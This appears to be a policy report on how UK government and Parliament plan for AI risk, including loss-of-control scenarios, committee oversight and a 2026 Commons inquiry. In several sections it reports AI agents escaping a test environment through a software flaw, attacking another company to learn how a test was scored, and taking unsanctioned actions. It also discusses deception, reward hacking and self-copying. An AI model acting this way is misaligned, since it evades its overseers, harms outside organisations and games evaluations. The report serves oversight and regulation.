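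They placed each of the 12 scenarios on a chart by severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They then drew two boundaries to separate three categories. A "deviation" causes less than about $1.4 billion in losses and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control exceeds that threshold and does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The four extinction scenarios are strict, and the other eight are bounded.

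The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 American national risk assessment, in which the Department of Homeland Security set how large a loss must be to count as a national-level event. Its threshold for a cyber attack on data was $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyber attacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was only $100 million. If an agent caused $500 million of damage to a water system, the taxonomy would class the event as a deviation because it uses the higher figure, although the American assessment would count an equally damaging cyber attack on that system as a national-level event. That much damage would also reach level 3 on the British cost scale, the same level as the register's group of cyber attacks on infrastructure.

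The scores are rough. For half the scenarios, the researchers used an existing cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other half they made their own approximate calculation. They also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, reasoning that harm which is harder to stop usually costs more. As a result, every scenario falls on a diagonal line, and both axes of the chart show the same measurement. A short catastrophe and a slow one of equal cost would occupy the same spot. Stix and colleagues say that cost may not be the perfect proxy and that their boundaries are not exact.

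The sample also has limits. Writers on loss of control tend to choose dramatic outcomes, and extinction is unusually easy to cost because everything is lost. The cheapest scenario on the chart costs about $30 billion, more than twenty times the boundary for a deviation. The researchers infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover smaller events, but the gap might equally mean that few people had written detailed accounts of them. Several real cases of smaller events occurred in the summer of 2026, and the taxonomy paper had already suggested that contained deviations might give early warning of worse events.

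A British risk owner can use the taxonomy to choose a scenario and make a first estimate of its impact, but not to estimate its likelihood, which the researchers deliberately left out.

### Earlier criticism of the method

Some of these problems predate the concern about AI. In 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning criticised the government's reliance on single worst-case scenarios, its handling of linked risks and the weakness of outside challenge. The Covid-19 Inquiry raised all three again in its 2024 Module 1 report, on how well Britain had prepared for a pandemic.

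Each criticism applies to AI. A plan built around one scenario, such as a model escaping from a laboratory, might be useless against an agent that a water company installed on purpose. Linked risks matter because many organisations may run the same model, so one fault could affect water, banking and hospitals on the same day. Challenge from outside government matters because much of the relevant expertise is in companies and universities.

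The government accepted much of this. In the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office (2023) declassified more risk information than ever before. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* had urged the government to look well beyond two years, and officials now do so for accidents and natural hazards, though not for malicious risks.

The government has been slower to move beyond single scenarios. Officials may add scenarios to an entry if the effects or the planning would differ substantially, and the register already has separate versions of flooding and of animal disease. The pandemic scenario now allows for all five routes by which a disease can spread. In its July 2025 reply to the inquiry, the UK Government promised to begin a wider review of the method late that year. The review was still under way in July 2026, when the Cabinet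 Office said that the review would consider multiple scenarios and that changes would follow from 2027, three years after the inquiry's report. Officials do not need to wait for the review before adding a scenario caused by an AI agent to the existing water entry.

The Cabinet Office has been building software called the Risk and Insight Navigator, which displays the classified assessment and lets users analyse connections between risks. It can show connections only between risks that somebody has entered. In mid-2025 only Cabinet Office teams could use it, and officials were testing it before giving other departments access.

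The government has gone further in opening its work to outside challenge. By mid-2025 it had set up five expert advisory groups and planned three more. It has since created a team to challenge officials' judgements of how well the country could respond to emergencies, and that team examined all 23 response capabilities in the 2026 review. The inquiry also wanted an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. The government agreed that more independent scrutiny was necessary, and in December 2025 the Cabinet Office piloted outside panels to examine its plans for the emergencies with the widest effects. Ministers can reshape such panels more easily than a statutory body. The panels also examine preparations for risks in the classified assessment, so they may miss a danger that the assessment omits.

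### Acute or chronic?

The practical case for an acute entry is that it triggers work that a chronic entry does not trigger automatically. A lead department first writes a plan, and if the impact is catastrophic, the Cabinet Office also writes a central plan that sets out when it would take over the response. The government has promised a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, and it gives priority for exercises to risks whose impact has risen substantially.

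Supporters of an acute entry also argue that a low probability does not justify delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* holds that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make the danger a national security priority, and proposes that governments watch for it with the warning indicators that intelligence agencies use. The 5 per cent figure is hypothetical, but even a 1 per cent chance over five years would be an ordinary score on the British scale. Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the risk of major AI incidents was growing as the technology spread.

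One argument for a chronic entry is that much of the danger from AI comes through other risks, whose owners already know their sectors. A separate AI entry might count the same water failure twice, or encourage the water department to leave the problem to someone else. Another argument is that the government describes chronic risks as ones it tackles mainly through changes in policy. Those changes would include rules on how companies test and contain their models, which have to be in place long before an emergency. Finally, if an official has to enter a probability, readers may trust it more than the official does.

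When a member of Parliament asked how the register had taken account of climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied that it focuses on discrete events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". That doesn't quite match the register's own method, which includes events with a chance below 0.2 per cent. An event therefore does not have to be likely to qualify, but it does have to be discrete, serious and plausible. A sudden loss of control over systems that run hospitals or water supplies would meet that test, whereas a gradual loss would not and belongs with the chronic risks.

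Treating AI as a chronic risk has also left Parliament with little to examine. The government's analysis of chronic risks named no department responsible for AI as a whole. In April 2026, nine months after it was published, four members of Parliament were still asking the government to share "the analysis made for managing" chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

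The strongest objection to an acute entry is that nobody can estimate the probability, but this is partly an objection to how the register uses probability. The government has begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that would assess the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's capacity to respond to them. Officials could apply that approach to AI without first agreeing on a probability. For example, they could run an exercise in which a water company's AI agent no longer follows its operators' instructions, and measure how long staff take to switch to manual control and get the model shut down.

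## The UK Parliament's two national security committees

Two committees of the British Parliament could question how the government plans for AI risks across departments. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy works mostly in public and decides for itself what to publish, but it has no right to see secret material. The Intelligence and Security Committee has a legal right to secret material, but ministers can withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. The Joint Committee's March 2026 report on the government's security strategy included a few paragraphs on AI, and the Intelligence and Security Committee had published little on AI by the end of 2025.

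### Membership, powers and access

| | Joint Committee | Intelligence and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 in 2026: 12 from the Commons and 10 from the Lords | Nine, from both Houses, none of them ministers |
| Appointment | Each House appoints its own members | The prime minister nominates members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then appoints its own |
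| Powers | Can require documents and written evidence, and examine witnesses | Can require information from the intelligence agencies and some other government bodies |
| Staff | Parliamentary staff and specialist advisers | A small office, still part of the Cabinet Office in 2025 |
| Secret material | No right of access, though ministers can offer confidential briefings | A right of access, which ministers can override |
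| Who can block publication | Nobody in government | The prime minister, for material that would harm the agencies' work |

The Joint Committee's members include Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, and the chairs of several other Commons committees. Like other select committees, it cannot order a minister to attend, so a department that declines an invitation risks little more than embarrassment. The committee can call on specialists elsewhere in Parliament. In January 2026 these specialists ran a private event on Russia for the committee, at which more than 40 people, including experts and former diplomats, challenged the government's assumptions. The committee could hold a similar event on loss of control of AI without seeing any secret material.

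The Intelligence and Security Committee's powers come from the Justice and Security Act 2013. It examines the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the three main intelligence agencies. It can also examine other intelligence and security work listed in a written agreement between the committee and the prime minister. It can usually look into an operation only after it has ended, and only if it is of significant national interest. Agency heads must supply the information the committee requests unless a minister decides to withhold it, but AI companies have no duty to supply information to the committee.

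The committee sends each report to the prime minister before it goes to Parliament. If the prime minister has material removed, the committee must tell Parliament. This process can also delay publication. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russia in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election. It was published only in July 2020, after a long wait for a new committee.

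The government has less control over the chair, whom the members elect. In July 2020 they chose Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, the candidate the government was widely reported to favour, and the Conservative Party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group for several months.

### The cleared committee and AI

From 2020 to 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee published inquiry reports on Russia, terrorism, China, foreign intelligence partnerships and Iran. None was about AI, although the 2023 report on China discussed it among the technologies in which China seeks an advantage. Members may have questioned the agencies about AI in private, but the rest of Parliament cannot know whether they did.

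The committee's statement on the new Chinese embassy in London suggests what a public verdict on AI might look like. In January 2026, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, the committee's cleared members announced that the government could satisfactorily manage the security concerns about the building, but that they were not convinced ministers had reconciled China's roles as economic partner and security threat. Other legislators learned these conclusions but could not check the evidence. With a similar statement on AI, Parliament would at least know whether people who had seen the classified scores thought them reasonable.

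The Intelligence and Security Committee has complained for years that its remit is too narrow. When Parliament debated the Justice and Security Act 2013, ministers said the committee would oversee substantially all of central government's intelligence and security work. The government later placed some of that work in policy departments, and the committee objected in annual reports published in 2022 and 2023 that ministers would not extend the written agreement on its remit to cover it. The government answered that those departments' select committees could scrutinise the work, but the committee said they cannot see the secret parts.

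This dispute affects AI because the AI Security Institute is part of the science department. By the government's reasoning, the institute should be scrutinised by a Commons committee that has no right to see its classified work.

In 2025 the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, warned that it might have to stop working without more money. He also objected that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, because the committee oversees part of that department. In 2023 members had complained that no prime minister had met them since December 2014. With these problems, the committee would struggle to take on a subject as technical as AI, whatever its legal powers.

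### The Joint Committee's inquiry into the 2025 strategy

The government published its National Security Strategy on 24 June 2025, and the Joint Committee opened an inquiry into it the same month. The inquiry focused on priorities, delivery and accountability, according to UK Parliament's *The National Security Strategy*. Members held seven public evidence sessions, received 31 written submissions and published their report on 27 March 2026.

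The committee's main finding was a gap between what the government had promised and how it intended to deliver it. Apart from the security minister's duties, the committee could not tell which department was responsible for which commitment. The Cabinet Office is supposed to coordinate the departments, but the committee doubted that its checks were strong enough. The strategy also had no published timings, which made it hard to tell whether anything was late, though the committee accepted that there might be good security reasons for keeping some dates private.

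The previous Joint Committee had already criticised the lead-department system in 2023, because it saw little oversight of whether departments were prioritising security and resilience. The Commons Defence Committee had also proposed a single minister for homeland security. Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, told the inquiry that such a minister was unnecessary because the Cabinet Office already coordinated the work.

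The committee also had trouble questioning officials and ministers. It could not question the National Security Adviser in public about the strategy, although its predecessors had done so in every previous parliament. The adviser did meet its members in private. The science department then declined to send a minister to the final hearing in January 2026, arguing that each department should be responsible for technology issues in its own field. The secretary of state later agreed to appear, but the two sides could not find a date before the committee published its report.

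That refusal matters for AI because the science department keeps the government's AI risk register and runs the AI Security Institute. The reasoning behind the refusal would make the health department answer for AI in hospitals and the defence ministry for AI in weapons, but nobody would clearly answer for a general-purpose model that failed in both at once.

The committee asked for four changes:

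- The government should report to it every year on progress, starting with an update alongside its response.
- It should publish an addendum to the strategy that assigned each commitment to a named minister.
- Departments should report at fixed points, for example to the National Security Adviser.
- The ministers responsible should appear before the committee regularly and on request.

### What the witnesses said about AI and what the committee used

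The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy held its inquiry's only session devoted to technology on 17 November 2025. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who has worked on AI since the late 1970s, gave evidence on "sovereign capability" in AI, meaning a capability Britain could rely on without depending on others. He argued in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that this means being able to understand, test and govern AI systems as well as develop, own or host them.

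Shadbolt then raised two possible failures that this capability could help detect. An AI system might deceive people, or its reward function (the score that guides its training) might be "hacked" in ways that produce very undesirable behaviour. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, mainly to find out how a test was scored. In November, the member asking the questions, Liam Byrne, had called Shadbolt's answer useful and returned to the strategy's list of ships, munitions, steel and batteries. He wanted to know whether the list was clear enough for companies to act on, which was a fair question for an inquiry into delivery.

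Baroness Kidron later asked Shadbolt whether Britain had an advantage while everyone was distracted by the largest technology companies. Shadbolt pointed to British work on alignment, making models follow the rules and norms people expect of them, and praised the AI Security Institute's part in it. Nobody followed up on this answer either. Shadbolt moved on to the shortage of skilled graduates, and the panel was already running late.

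Much of the other evidence treated AI as something Britain needed more of. Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore, wanted the country to build on its strength in training autonomous agents against each other. Haydn Gaukroger, a retired army officer who had run Britain's drone programme for Ukraine, thought owning the software that makes a drone autonomous mattered more than owning the drone itself. Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, told members that the government's ability to gather and analyse technical intelligence was inadequate, even when the information was public. This broader criticism also applies to risk assessment.

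The committee used some of this. It repeated Shadbolt's definition of a sovereign AI capability but left out deception and reward hacking. It also quoted Shadbolt's remark that graduates could do with more time in the lab, but not the comments just before it on alignment and the AI Security Institute.

AI appears by name in fewer than ten of the report's 164 numbered paragraphs. The committee mentioned it as one of the changes unsettling European security, as a possible source of Chinese misinformation and data exploitation through the chatbot DeepSeek, and as a military capability worth having. The committee also praised Britain's AI talent, but did not discuss loss of control, the AI Security Institute or the science department's risk register.

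Only one recommendation mentions AI. The committee wanted the government, when signing a new treaty or economic agreement, to publish a statement of the security issues it had considered, including "AI-enabled harms".

A broader recommendation could still affect planning for AI. The committee asked the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body founded in 2025, to check emergency plans against the worst-case scenarios in the National Risk Register. The committee could not find out whether the academy would look at sophisticated attacks that use new technologies. The government agreed to the checks and promised that the academy's expert panels would read the plans and interview the officials responsible.

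The committee aimed to avoid repeating other committees' work, and the strategy ranged from nuclear weapons to foreign aid. AI safety got its own Commons inquiry in autumn 2026. Even so, the Joint Committee was well placed to ask who would take charge if an AI system caused problems in several sectors at once, because its findings about unclear responsibility led directly to that question.

### The government's response

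The government's reply, which the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published on 24 June 2026, met few of the committee's requests on accountability. Officials had assigned lead and supporting departments to the strategy's objectives and required them to report periodically on progress, but the government did not publish the assignments. It offered public sessions, and confidential ones where appropriate, but did not agree to annual updates. It accepted that ministers should attend when called, but wanted to decide which were best placed to do so. On AI, the government mentioned a £500 million fund to strengthen Britain's own industry but did not mention safety.

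The committee's chair, Matt Western, wrote back with seven further questions. The minister he wrote to had left the post by the time the security minister, Jarvis (2026), answered on 25 August. Jarvis promised to update members "where appropriate" but set no deadline. Asked who was responsible for what, Jarvis named the home secretary for making Britain a harder target, the defence secretary for readiness to fight a war, and the whole government for sovereign capabilities, which include AI.

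Jarvis also rejected the proposal on treaties, which was the committee's only recommendation to mention AI. He argued that a statement would be of little value if a treaty raised no security issues, and that if it did, the details would probably be too sensitive to publish. He said officials would instead consider how to remind departments to take security into account during negotiations.

Secrecy justifies some of these refusals better than others. The government declined to publish a list of the sovereign capabilities it wants, partly because the list could show hostile states where Britain is weak. That is a reasonable concern, and Jarvis offered to discuss it with the committee in a secure setting. But a list of responsible ministers would reveal no such weakness, and the government could keep it from going out of date after a reshuffle by listing posts instead of people.

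The government plans to spend 1.5 per cent of national income on security and resilience by 2027, and the committee also wanted to know what new protection this would buy. In a Commons debate on 29 June, recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker for the committee complained of "only vague answers". Jarvis's August letter listed types of spending that could count towards the target, such as protecting infrastructure and defending networks, but named no projects. Parliament therefore cannot tell from these answers whether any of the money will go towards preparing for AI incidents.

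### The withheld assessment on biodiversity loss

The Joint Committee could read the strategy it was examining, but the Environmental Audit Committee, which checks environmental policy across government, had to question ministers about a security assessment without official access to the full version.

In January 2026 the government published 14 pages on how the collapse of ecosystems around the world could threaten British security and prosperity, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026). The committee's chair, Toby Perkins, opened a hearing on 18 May by saying he understood that officials had written the assessment for use inside government, and that ministers had released a shortened version after a freedom of information request (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

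Members learned more from the press. Carla Denyer told the hearing that ITV and others had reported details missing from the public version, including a warning that shrinking Himalayan rivers could lead to a nuclear incident between China, India and Pakistan. She had not seen the full version, which the committee had asked to read in confidence. The government was still considering the request.

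The witnesses could not supply the missing information. Richard Nugee, a retired general who had written a report on climate change for the Ministry of Defence, believed that the intelligence agencies had produced the assessment but did not know who had commissioned it. He thought the published version was stark enough to act on. The ministry had never released his own 120-page report, but it had published an accurate summary and acted on it.

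Two other witnesses disagreed. Sarah Redicker, an environmental social scientist, wanted to see the evidence behind the strongest claims. Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London argued that without knowing how officials had described the threat, it was hard to judge whether the government's response matched it. Nugee's argument works if the aim is to warn the public, but a committee judging whether ministers are doing enough needs the detail that Redicker and Chandler asked for.

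The second hearing, on 8 July, did not even settle who owned the assessment. The Cabinet Office had declined to attend and told the committee that the assessment was an environment department publication. In the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from that day, the environment minister Mary Creagh called it a cross-government document and cited a convention against discussing how officials produce such assessments. One of her officials accepted that the timing of its release was directly linked to the freedom of information request, but maintained that the 14 pages had always been meant for the public.

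By then officials had refused to let the committee read the full version, even under strict confidentiality. Perkins pointed out that The Times, ITV and many members had seen leaked copies. Creagh would not comment on different versions. Members and the minister also spent part of the hearing working out whether they were talking about the same document, because the environment department had produced a separate internal report on the future of critical systems.

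In a letter to the committee on 14 July, Creagh denied that the government had briefed journalists on information it was withholding from members (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Under Secretary of State for Nature*, 2026). The denial does not explain why members could not read that information in confidence.

If the intelligence agencies did write the assessment, the Intelligence and Security Committee could have asked for it but could not simply have passed it to the Environmental Audit Committee. Canada has a cleared committee of its own, and any such committee can leave a similar gap if the members who know a subject best lack access.

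The science department's AI risk register presents much the same problem, because Parliament knows about it but has not read it. A committee could ask to read it in confidence, but the biodiversity case suggests ministers might refuse. A freedom of information request might produce a summary, although the law exempts material that the government needs to withhold to protect national security. Members might get further by asking when officials last updated the register, how many loss-of-control scenarios it contains and which minister is responsible for each. Ministers would find it harder to argue that answering those questions would help an enemy.

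## The House of Commons inquiry into AI safety, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two House of Commons committees examined the summer's incidents involving AI agents. The second, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned four AI companies and the AI Security Institute in one afternoon. Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The inquiry depended on companies attending voluntarily. By early December ministers had taken up several of the committee's themes but had not announced any new legal power over the companies that build frontier AI.

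### How the subject changed committees

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was the first to act. On 4 September its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, who had just become a minister for AI attending Cabinet. She asked what the July incident at OpenAI meant for British policy and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked how confident the government was in companies' pre-release testing and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

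Onwurah's letter also raised a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She asked for answers by 18 September.

By then the government had reorganised its departments, and Narayan held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Commons committees usually each cover a government department, so the subject moved to the committee that already oversaw business, chaired by Liam Byrne of the governing Labour Party. The committee still signed letters as the Business and Trade Committee on 7 September, but had taken the new department's name by 22 September.

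The committee already knew something about AI. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that members questioned Narayan and two other ministers about AI and jobs on 8 July. Byrne had also taken part in the Joint Committee's inquiry into the security strategy, which covered AI safety only briefly.

The committee's relations with the AI Security Institute started badly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Although the institute is a public body with no commercial reason to avoid Parliament, the committee got a workable date only after rebuking it publicly.

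### The minister's statement of 7 September

Three days after Onwurah's letter, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament the government's account of the summer's events. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported agents acting beyond what their operators intended. In one case, agents used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment.

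Narayan told members that all of these events happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some environments were misconfigured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. He argued that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He also said that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards.

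If he meant the organisations that the agents broke into, the two claims together imply that the failure lay with the developers and testers. Most of the measures he listed, however, would strengthen the defences of possible victims. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, would require essential services such as health, energy and transport to manage cyber threats. The government was also spending £210 million on the security of public services and £90 million over three years on the wider economy.

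The most direct response was a new capability to deal with incidents involving AI agents. It shares £115 million with a programme on AI and biosecurity, and Narayan did not say how the money would be divided. The capability could help contain an incident, but he did not say whether its staff would have any authority over a company whose model was causing it. He also promised to consider stronger protections for autonomous systems through existing cyber security rules and guidance.

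The statement covered the first of Onwurah's questions, but Narayan did not identify any duty on developers to report incidents or say whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. When Byrne's committee pressed for the government's position on regulation, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September, enclosing a newspaper article he had written on the subject. He said ministers were examining how existing institutions and rules needed to change and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That position rules nothing in or out, so a committee cannot easily measure progress against it.

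### The hearing of 13 October

The committee invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 22 September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) said it was likely to ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, and what would stop competition from driving safety standards down. It was also likely to ask whether they would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour, evaded safeguards, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing.

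All four companies attended the hearing. It had three panels of about an hour each, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Four researchers, including former employees of AI companies, appeared first. The companies followed, and then de Zoete appeared with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the new department. This order let members put the researchers' criticisms to the companies straight away.

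Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told members that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". Kokotajlo had felt pressure to soften his public remarks, and alleged that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. But he left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since.

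Former employees can describe how a company makes decisions, which few outsiders see, but their knowledge goes out of date. Current staff know more but are less free to speak. At least three of the four company witnesses were policy executives, and Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, is also a member of the House of Lords. The four companies shared an hour, so each had about fifteen minutes, enough time to establish whether it accepts a rule but not to test how it contains its agents.

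The companies did not present a common position. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He added that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act. As chair, Byrne had reason to make the hearing sound dramatic to the press, but the admission he reported matches what Narayan had written three weeks earlier.

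### The ten gaps

The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November. The Joint Committee's strategy inquiry had taken nine months. Seven of the business committee's eleven members belonged to the governing party, with two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. They found that Britain had:

1. no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds
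2. no legal power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
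9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models, which developers cannot recall because anyone can download and run them. The committee thought no single law would close all ten gaps. It proposed combining targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It wanted the government to explain how these would fit together.

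Five of the gaps bear most closely on planning for emergencies.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger at which somebody has to act, for example by delaying a release. The National Risk Register does not set one, because a high score does not oblige anyone to stop the activity that creates the risk. For frontier AI, companies therefore decide how much risk the public should bear. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that a government accountable to Parliament should make that decision.

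Ministers would first have to choose what to measure. Koopman reports that members heard of an Anthropic employee who considered a 5 per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. A planner could not use that figure on its own, because it has no time period and does not describe the resulting harm. Rough describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are. A threshold based on probability would therefore be hard to enforce, because a company could dispute the estimate.

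A threshold based on what a model can do would be easier to test. The AI Security Institute already measures the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete. Narayan told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend. At that rate, models would pass a threshold set at four times today's performance in ten months. Parliament could put the principle in law and let officials revise the figures, which would fit the committee's view that regulation must become more flexible.

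### Access to models

The institute can test the models that companies give it, do its own research, advise ministers and work with developers on problems before release. It cannot require a company to hand over a model, nor can it delay a release because of what it finds. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

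Cooperation has still produced a good deal. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to proceedings published by Westminster Brief. Ministers say less about where cooperation is missing. In January a member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models early, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. Parliament therefore hears about some successes but cannot tell which companies, if any, have refused.

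A statute could require a company to give testers access to a model a set time before release, with a penalty for refusing. It would also need to define what that access includes. Testers learn more from a version with its safeguards removed than from the version the public will use, and they may need the company's internal records to understand how the model behaved in training.

More access would also mean the institute held more dangerous systems. Its agents took unsanctioned actions in tests where staff had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now tightening internet restrictions and monitoring tests as they run. Any law that gives the institute stronger powers should hold it to the same containment standards as the companies.

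### Incident reporting

Officials currently depend on companies to report incidents voluntarily. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help with some incidents. It would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and would cover essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

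A reporting duty of that kind applies when a service covered by the law is attacked. A hospital might have to report an agent that broke into its systems, but there might be no attack to report if the agent deceived its testers, or copied itself to another machine and engineers caught it in time. The committee's September questions to the companies covered these cases. A useful law would require developers to report incidents, including near misses.

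It would also have to specify who receives the reports. Companies will be more candid if officials can keep technical details confidential, but Parliament needs at least the number and type of incidents. An annual summary would give both a committee and the officials who score national risks information they could use.

### Control of systems inside companies

Rules that apply only once a company releases a model would not have covered any of the incidents in Narayan's statement, because they all happened during testing or development. Companies also use their newest models for their own work, including AI research, before releasing them.

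In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) summarised METR's outside assessment for the committee on Anthropic's behalf. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agreed.

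In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, the AI Security Institute said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It was also unsure whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of Burnham reading parts of the letter aloud.

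This shortens the warning time for planners. A government that first examines a model at release may be examining one that the company has already used internally for months to write code. But British rules on internal use would be hard to enforce because most of the leading developers train their models abroad. Google DeepMind is the clearest case where British inspectors could visit the people doing the work, because its headquarters are in London.

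### The power to stop a system

The committee found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. Staff in the new incident response capability might therefore work out which model was disrupting a water company and still have to ask the developer to switch it off.

A proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a shutdown power. The bill suits such a power because it already covers data centres, where operators could carry out a shutdown order. The government plans a more modest amendment that would commit ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

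A shutdown power would need a clear trigger and a named person to use it, since an incident could spread while departments argued over who was in charge. Ministers would also have to consider what else depends on the model. If hospitals and banks were using it, a shutdown order could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. An order limited to one customer or one function would often be safer, but it would require technical knowledge that perhaps only the developer would have.

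Even a well-drafted order would not stop copies of a model running abroad or an open-weight model running on private computers. British data centres would have to obey it, and companies with British customers would have good reason to. The power would therefore be more useful against a failure in a known British service than against the lasting loss of control that worries planners most.

### The case against new powers

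In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said the government "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a place where regulation has damaged innovation. The speaker disagreed with this hesitation to regulate, and noted that the government was already legislating on cyber security across many sectors.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee calculated that growth at the top of that range would bring up to £38 billion in extra output a year. It argued that safety rules would help the country achieve such gains because people will not adopt a technology they distrust. The OECD estimates do not settle the matter because they do not include the cost of regulation. Rules confined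 to a few frontier developers would probably cost the rest of the economy little, unless those developers responded by releasing their models late in Britain or not at all.

A stronger objection is that Britain has limited power over the companies that make advanced models. The committee accepted that most of these models come from firms outside British jurisdiction. Britain can set conditions for selling to British customers, but a company might decide that the market is not worth the trouble. It might also give the AI Security Institute only the help that the law required. Ministers would risk the early access the institute already has in return for a right they might struggle to enforce.

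Narayan's account of the summer supports the argument that, if ordinary security practice would have prevented the incidents, the country may need better practice more than new powers. It supports making those practices compulsory at least as strongly, because they were already available and well-funded organisations, including the government's own institute, had not followed them closely enough.

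Not all of the companies oppose rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Burnham told committee chairs that people in the leading laboratories had said intervention was needed. But companies may prefer international rules, which would also bind their competitors, so they might not accept a British law stricter than other countries' laws.

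### Other committees

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both Houses, reached a similar conclusion but started from different concerns, including biased profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places and sexualised deepfakes. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, describes many regulators with partial responsibility and none that coordinates them. Members also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the chair, Alex Sobel, called for a new law and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

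That finding weakens the government's reliance on existing regulators, because a general-purpose model used in several sectors may fall to none of them.

The Treasury Committee approached the subject through cyber security. Its *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) is a letter about frontier AI models dated 25 June, before the OpenAI incident. The National Cyber Security Centre (2026) replied on 16 July, and the committee published both letters on 2 September. Counting the science committee, at least four parliamentary committees were examining AI risks within a few months, and three of them sought answers from different parts of government.

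### What followed the report

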